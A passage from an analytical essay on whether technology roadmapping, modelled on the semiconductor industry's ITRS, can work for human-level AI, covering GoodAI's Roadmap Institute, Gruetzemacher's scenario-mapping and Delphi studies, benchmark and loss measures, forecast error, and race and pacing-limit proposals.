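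This was a sensible response to the trouble in 2009, since someone can compare researchers' routes even if the researchers won't agree on one. The Institute resembled the ITRS in aiming for a shared vocabulary, but Rosa and Feyereisl don't mention the semiconductor roadmap, nor does Rosa in his interview, and there is no good reason to think it was the model.

Rosa and Feyereisl included one sample comparison, between GoodAI's training environment, School for AI, and CommAI-env, which came out of a roadmap by Tomas Mikolov, Armand Joulin and Marco Baroni. Both start with very simple tasks and progress to harder ones. School for AI places the system in a visual world, while in CommAI-env it only receives messages from a teacher. Rosa and Feyereisl suspected that starting from language would make it harder to tell which tasks are easy, because a system with no experience of a physical world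 has fewer constraints on how it represents meaning. Their comparison is clear and useful, though School for AI was their own environment.

They said the Institute would do this kind of analysis daily, but it published very little. The Institute's own list of publications, GoodAI's *Proposals* page, has three items, two of them about avoiding a race to build AGI.

On 10 May 2017, according to GoodAI's list of its events, the Institute took part in a Berlin conference with a session on "How to get to general AI fast?" Less than three weeks later, it had changed subject and held a workshop in Prague on how to stop developers from racing. In *Avoiding the Precipice*, Afanasjeva, Feyereisl and colleagues (2017) describe the worry that the first company to build AGI might gain a lead nobody could close, and that every developer would therefore be tempted to neglect safety to get there first.

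The six participants in Prague used two kinds of chart. The first shows a series of situations down the page, with the relevant people, actions and risks grouped around each one. The second starts when an imaginary company builds the first AGI. Its nodes are situations, its links are decisions by the company, a government or someone else, and its colours mark good and bad outcomes. Afanasjeva and colleagues call these charts roadmaps, but the charts are closer to scenarios because they set no technical target.

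The participants also couldn't choose a timescale. One suggestion was to plan for a 25 percent chance that general AI would arrive within 15 years and a 75 percent chance that it would arrive in 15 to 400 years. That range is probably too wide to help a supplier of lithography machines plan its work.

A second workshop followed in Tokyo in October 2017. GoodAI then offered $15,000 in prizes for ideas on reducing the risks of an AI race. Its *Roadmapping the AI race to help ensure safe development of AGI* (2018) accompanied a chart of three imaginary scenarios. After that, the Institute seems to have wound down without an announcement. The 2021/22 research plan on GoodAI's *Roadmap* page replaced the ordered list of skills with four broad areas, such as lifelong learning. The biography on Rosa's blog now describes a focus on games and on autonomous agents for game characters and drones.

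### Gruetzemacher's case against roadmapping

Ross Gruetzemacher, who has written more than most about how to chart the path to human-level AI, is a critic of roadmapping. Gruetzemacher and Paradice mention the eight purposes and eight formats that Phaal's group identified, and accept that the method is flexible and widely used. But they argue in a footnote that research on human-level AI is unique because it tries to create an artificial mind, and "consequently, technology roadmapping fails".

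The evidence for this is weak, because it comes from a single meeting of 13 people, the 2009 workshop. Adams and colleagues cite no literature on technology roadmapping, and their paper contains no weighted needs, dated technical targets or competing technologies with timelines. But Garcia and Bray's procedure starts with agreeing on the product, and the workshop had trouble with roughly that step. A larger, better organised group would probably have had the same trouble.

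Gruetzemacher and Paradice still wanted a map, but they expected it to look more like a sprawling network of suburban streets than a motorway. They proposed to draw it with what they call scenario mapping, in which each scenario is a node in a network and arrows show which developments help to cause which others. A scenario can be as small as a single future technology. Traditional scenario planning works with two to eight scenarios, while these networks have no fixed limit.

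They discuss three existing methods of this kind. In scenario network mapping, about 20 people spend several days building a network of typically 30 to 50 scenarios, each of which can be broken into smaller ones. A cognitive map is a simpler diagram of what people believe causes what. A fuzzy cognitive map adds numbers, so that a node can be partly true and an arrow can be strong or weak.

A network can show many possible paths to human-level AI better than a single line can. But Gruetzemacher and Paradice concede that people don't normally use these methods to map the technical parts of a new technology. They also call the 2009 workshop's failure the best evidence for the new techniques. That doesn't follow, since the failure might equally mean that nobody knew enough to draw any kind of map.

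### Judgmental distillation mapping

None of the three methods produces a full set of probabilities and dates, so in 2019 Gruetzemacher proposed one that would. Judgmental distillation mapping works roughly like this:

1. The forecasters collect trends, existing forecasts and scenarios from earlier workshops or interviews.
2. They break this material into pieces and take it to experts in several rounds of interviews and questionnaires. An expert might see the extrapolation of a trend and have to say whether it is reasonable, and if not, why.
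3. They boil the answers down to a network of about 6 to 30 technologies, with arrows for what depends on what.
4. For the nearest technologies, they use established forecasting methods to estimate the chance of arrival by each date.
5. A computer works out dates for the more distant technologies by simulation. In each run it draws arrival dates for the nearest ones and follows the arrows. Thousands of runs give a spread of dates.
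6. The results go into the next round, perhaps a year later.

Here is the arithmetic for a single date, with invented numbers. Technology A has a 0.5 chance of arriving by 2035 and technology B has a 0.6 chance, and the two are independent, so news about one tells us nothing about the other. If a later system needs both:

chance = 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30

If either one is enough, the system fails to arrive only when both are missing:

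chance = 1 − (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.80

The forecasts for A and B are identical in the two cases, so the difference comes entirely from how the experts drew the arrows. The participants in 2009 couldn't agree on this sort of thing. The method shows how much their disagreement matters, though it doesn't remove it.

Independence is also a strong assumption. If A and B both depend on cheaper computing, they will tend to arrive together. The last column of this table takes the extreme case, in which A never arrives without B:

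| The system needs | Independent | A never arrives without B |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Either A or B | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Missing nodes are a worse problem. The 0.30 is too high if the system also needs a technology C that no expert thought of, and too low if there is another route that they all missed. The calculation also allows no time for combining the parts into a system, whereas chipmakers found that fitting a new insulator into a working chip could take years.

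The method is also expensive because it needs many experts. The forecasters who run it make many of the decisions about what to ask and how to combine the answers. Gruetzemacher's original illustration used randomly assigned inputs, so it showed what a map would look like but did not make any predictions.

### The Delphi study and what came after

Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, then asked other experts what the field should work on. They used a Delphi study, a survey in rounds in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the replies and then respond again. They invited 32 people with experience in areas such as economics and forecasting, and 15 took part. In the first round the participants suggested research questions and methods. In the second, 12 of them scored the suggestions from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility. These are some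 of the average scores:

| Question or method | Importance | Feasibility | People scoring importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to validate forecasts | 4.62 | 3.84 | 8 |
| Hybrid methods (statistics plus judgment) | 4.52 | 3.78 | 6 |
| How to identify the most plausible paths to transformative AI | 4.20 | 2.83 | 9 |
| Extrapolating trends | 4.07 | 4.40 | 6 |
| Scenario analysis | 3.59 | 4.08 | 9 |

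Transformative AI is AI that could reshape society, whether or not it matches people at everything. The question about paths to transformative AI is close to the one a roadmap is meant to answer. The experts considered this question important but well below average in feasibility, which fits the record of earlier attempts. The high score for hybrid methods supports Gruetzemacher's general approach, since judgmental distillation mapping is a hybrid method. Scenario analysis, the family his mapping methods belong to, scored slightly below the average of 3.64 for the importance of methods.

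Differences this small don't mean much with six to nine people scoring each item. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge the missing scores and suspect that people who run forecasting projects were overrepresented compared with researchers.

Roadmapping isn't among the 29 methods that the experts scored. The experts had suggested the methods themselves, so apparently they didn't think of roadmapping, though professional forecasters would naturally suggest forecasting methods. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention the semiconductor roadmap only in a footnote, where they write that the industry adopted Moore's law for its roadmap because the curve had predicted progress so well. They add that Moore's law might count as a successful long-term forecast, though it was partly self-fulfilling.

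They also say that nobody had yet demonstrated the new forecasting frameworks, including Gruetzemacher's, in practice. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher 2020), his doctoral dissertation of the same year, however, reports that he "developed and demonstrated" two new scenario mapping methods and produced forecasts with two of the techniques he tried. A demonstration shows that people can carry out a method, but not that its forecasts are good. The Delphi experts put this question of validation first, and Gruetzemacher doesn't appear to have published a validation of his maps, or to have changed his mind about roadmapping.

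## Whether the semiconductor analogy holds for AI

Gruetzemacher's verdict that roadmapping fails for human-level AI rests on one workshop, which is too little to settle the matter. A better test is to take what the chipmakers relied on and ask whether AI has it too. Anyone who wants to copy them needs four premises:

1. Researchers agree on a measure of progress.
2. Progress on that measure is regular enough to schedule.
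3. Experts can name the obstacles in advance and divide up the work of removing them.
4. Competitors will share enough of their plans, and a shared target does more good than harm.

### An agreed measure

Half-pitch was a length in nanometres from which each supplier could derive its own target. AI researchers mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, and models keep reaching the top of the scale. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and human researchers checked, traces the history of MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects. GPT-3 scored about 43 percent in 2020, when human experts scored around 90 percent. GPT-4 reached 86.4 percent in 2023, and many leading models have since scored in the high 80s, too close together for the test to be much use in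 comparing them. If a 15-year roadmap drawn in 2020 had used MMLU as its measure, it would have become useless within about three years.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates how long skilled people need for a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This length, which METR calls the model's time horizon, has no built-in ceiling, but the tasks in the set limit how long a horizon METR can measure. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval that ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the model could already do nearly everything in the set.

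*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated the measurements. The new set has tasks that are more open-ended and much longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse where the work needed judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful.

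Hours of human work are also an uneven unit for measuring AI capability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. In semiconductors, by contrast, shrinking half-pitch to 0.7 times its previous value roughly doubled chip density whatever the starting size.

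A long horizon on a test may not carry over to real work. A March 2026 entry on METR's *Notes* page reports that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass a popular benchmark's automatic tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimated horizons with company data on real research work, both at an 80 percent success rate. The estimates were 33 times longer than the horizons OpenAI saw internally and 41 times longer than those Google saw. The estimates were converted from general capability scores, so the conversion may account for some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

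The newest candidate is pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a language model predicts unseen text. If a model gives a probability of 1/4 to the word that comes next, its loss on that word is −ln(1/4), or about 1.39. The model's score is its average loss over a long text, and lower is better. Perplexity is the same measure on another scale (*e* raised to the power of the loss). In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that AI developers should use this measure to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. He published OpenAI's own figures to begin the comparison.

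Loss has several advantages as a measure of AI capabilities. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that it has remained useful while many benchmarks became obsolete, and that improvements in loss have accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, adds that researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Kaplan is chief science officer at Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, so two competing laboratories at least take loss seriously.

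But loss doesn't show which tasks a model can do, so a planner can't use a loss curve to predict when AI will be able to run a laboratory. Lorica reports that OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He also quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's observation that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

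Companies could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It gives any text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite and it looks weak. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. Companies' figures are also hard to compare because loss depends on the test text and on how a model splits text into pieces, though Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fix much of this with a shared dataset.

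A defender of the analogy can reply that half-pitch was a proxy too. The goal was faster and cheaper chips, and half-pitch was a good target for as long as shrinking it delivered them. The ITRS also had a row for each technical requirement, so an AI roadmap could use several measures. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, found that stable units are hard to find for most technologies. A television set today, for example, is hardly the same product as one from decades ago. This reply supports part of the premise. Laboratories could probably agree on a measure for one stage of training, but they have no comparable measure of what the finished system can do.

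### Regular enough to schedule

Farmer and Lafond also provide the best evidence for the second premise. They gathered cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and dropped 13 that showed no clear improvement. For each of the other 53, they made forecasts from past dates by extending the recent trend, then compared them with what happened. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or badly enough to make forecasting pointless.

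They treat progress as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock with variance σ². The shocks accumulate, so a bad year isn't made up later. A forecaster estimates the drift by averaging the last *m* yearly steps and projects it τ years ahead. The forecast can then go wrong in two ways. The τ future shocks add up to a variance of τσ². The estimated drift is also slightly off, with a variance of σ²/*m*, and projecting it over τ years multiplies that variance by τ². Together:

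error variance ≈ σ²(τ + τ²/*m*)

If the forecaster knows σ, the expected squared error of a forecast ten years ahead is σ²(10 + 100/20) = 15σ² with 20 past steps and σ²(10 + 100/5) = 30σ² with five. If the forecaster has to estimate σ from the same short record, the expected ratio of squared error to the estimated σ² rises to about 16.8 with 20 steps and 60 with five.

A roadmap needs dates, so it helps to convert the error into years by dividing its standard deviation by the yearly drift. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the logarithm of transistor cost fell by 0.50 a year, with a σ of 0.24. They also found that faster-improving technologies tend to be noisier, and the line they fitted implies a σ of about 0.40 for a technology improving that fast. For a ten-year forecast with known σ, the typical errors are:

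| Past steps | Error variance | Transistors | Typical technology improving as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15σ² | 1.9 years | 3.1 years |
| 5 | 30σ² | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |

A supplier building a machine can tolerate an error of two years in ten. The real errors would be somewhat larger, because good years tend to follow good years, as Farmer and Lafond found. The technology that chipmakers were scheduling was unusually steady, though this may have been partly a result of the scheduling itself.

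The formula assumes constant drift, but the drift in AI may have changed. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to Pachocki's figures for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times faster. A forecaster who extended the first line would have expected the next year's improvement to take about seven years, and more data from before the break would only have made them more confident in that forecast.

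The cause of the break is unclear. The commenter gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research all at once. If so, progress is uneven, and a roadmap with a long enough horizon might still work. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks AI could help produce a burst of new training algorithms as early as 2027, which would make any schedule based on past progress too slow. Mowshowitz also mentions the possibility that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though he doubts it. OpenAI concedes that the test text was small.

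Other measures don't show the same break. Epoch AI, a research group, found that three of its four capability metrics sped up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, long before the change in loss. The blogger nostalgebraist, in a late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each roughly doubled its pace once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. METR researchers have since suggested that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, which could explain why OpenAI's loss figures break the trend when broader capability indexes don't. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes this as a hypothesis in a lightly reviewed note. Whatever its cause, the disagreement is a problem for a roadmap because the projected date of the next milestone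 depends on which curve the roadmap's makers extend.

Estimates of how fast time horizons grow also disagree. Sarma and colleagues give a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, while Newsroom America gives four. Starting from the five hours of Claude Opus 4.5, the best model METR had measured by January 2026, a seven-month doubling time gives about 16 hours a year later, and a four-month doubling time gives 40. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours. By early March, with Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, she considered her forecasts for software much too conservative. Survey forecasts are even less stable. In one survey cited by Sarma and colleagues, researchers' median date for AI that outperforms people at every task moved 13 years earlier in a single year, to 2047.

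Computing supply looks like a better candidate for a roadmap. Chips need factories and data centres need electricity, so supply can't jump overnight as an algorithm can. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing, which follow from hardware economics, as a highly robust signal and specific dates for human-level AI as a weak one. But computing is only an input, so a roadmap could be fairly accurate about how much of it laboratories will have in three years and still be badly wrong about what they will do with it.

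### Naming the obstacles and dividing the work

The chip roadmap's red cells were useful when engineers knew what would fail and roughly when, as with the leaking gate insulator. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, looked for something similar in robotics roadmaps and found little method behind them. The milestones for 5, 10 and 15 years ahead were typically qualitative and often seemed to be based on intuition. The roadmaps also used different metrics and divided the field differently. Brundage knew of no detailed, explicit roadmap for AI itself.

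Brundage thought a roadmap could help policymakers even without dates, by giving a plausible order in which tasks become easy to automate. He also saw that integration would need its own forecast, because having one system that handles language well and another that sees well doesn't mean a single system can do both. Chipmakers had learned a similar lesson from porous insulators, which were hard to integrate with the rest of the chip.

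AI researchers can name some obstacles today. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that language models will use up high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032. This is close to a red cell because it has a quantity, a range of dates and no certain solution. Another candidate is reinforcement learning's dependence on automatic checking. Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. That obstacle is specific enough to work on, though nobody has quantified it.

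People working on AI do not agree that these things are obstacles. No engineer in 1998 thought that electrons would stop leaking if chipmakers simply carried on, but a large camp in AI believes roughly the equivalent about its own problems. Sarma and colleagues describe one group that expects larger versions of current systems to be sufficient and another that expects deep learning to need new architectures. Some in the second group doubt that current systems could even help to invent those architectures. People with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching whether models trained at a cost of $10 billion or more can handle genuinely new tasks. That would be informative, but it would reveal an obstacle only after the models had been built.

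Recent experience supports the optimists for now. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises a METR assessment of Anthropic that found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025 (the plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times) and no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. If there is no bottleneck, a roadmap would have no obstacles to list, but there may be one that nobody has seen.

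Dividing the work is harder still. The 2009 workshop and GoodAI hoped to divide intelligence into skills, much as chipmakers divided a half-pitch target among their suppliers. But Pachocki describes today's many techniques as mostly harnessing the intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of text. If he is right, a laboratory can't order planning from one supplier and language from another, because both come from the same training run. Separate organisations can still supply inputs such as chips, electricity, data and tests. A roadmap for those inputs would look much more like the ITRS, but it wouldn't chart AI capabilities.

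### Sharing plans and a common target

Chipmakers could share their manufacturing plans because they depended on the same suppliers and competed on chip design. AI laboratories compete on the methods and capabilities that a roadmap would have to describe, and they can adopt a better training algorithm without waiting for equipment suppliers to prepare for it.

When METR assessed how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that the assessors found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic's stated aim was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a respectable reason, arguably a safety reason, and it would also justify keeping a roadmap secret.

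Still, AI laboratories do share some data. Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures because he thought shared safety measures were urgent, though he admits that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. Kaplan, who remarks that laboratories rarely share such data, released Anthropic's curve less than two weeks later. But both companies disclosed results they already had. The ITRS described what companies would need several years ahead, and neither laboratory has published anything like that about its training methods.

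Moore's law became partly self-fulfilling, and Sarma and colleagues argue that AI forecasts also shape what they predict. Optimistic forecasts attract money and talent and make regulation seem urgent, which may speed up development. Pessimistic forecasts may reduce investment or make people complacent. Sarma and colleagues don't think this influence is bad in itself. They cite the semiconductor roadmaps as an example of forecasts becoming a useful common target, and they expect shared timelines to help people coordinate safety research, infrastructure and regulation. They also warn that forecasters and laboratory staff belong to the same circles, so they may all make the same mistake and then reinforce it.

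Chipmakers tried to beat the dates in their roadmaps, which did the public no harm. But if AI laboratories treated a published date for human-level AI the same way, each would have a reason to move its plans forward, and cutting safety testing would be an obvious way to save time. GoodAI held a workshop in 2017 to discuss this kind of race.

Another forecast of human-level AI would probably change little, because the race is already on and such forecasts are common. A roadmap that the laboratories drew up together would be different, because it would also show each of them what its rivals intended to do and when.

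Pachocki's proposal avoids some of this by setting limits instead of targets. In Kaplan's summary, laboratories would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and wouldn't cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. An ITRS cell gave a value to reach by a certain year, but these limits are tied to milestones rather than dates, so no laboratory can win by reaching a limit early.

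Lorica, drawing on Kaplan's post, notes that a limit on pretraining would give laboratories an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which the limit doesn't cover. Larsen and colleagues support the proposal but worry about what they call overhang. Researchers would keep finding better algorithms while the limit held, and the companies would accumulate them. If the laboratories later relaxed the limit, or one of them broke it, much of the delayed progress could arrive at once.
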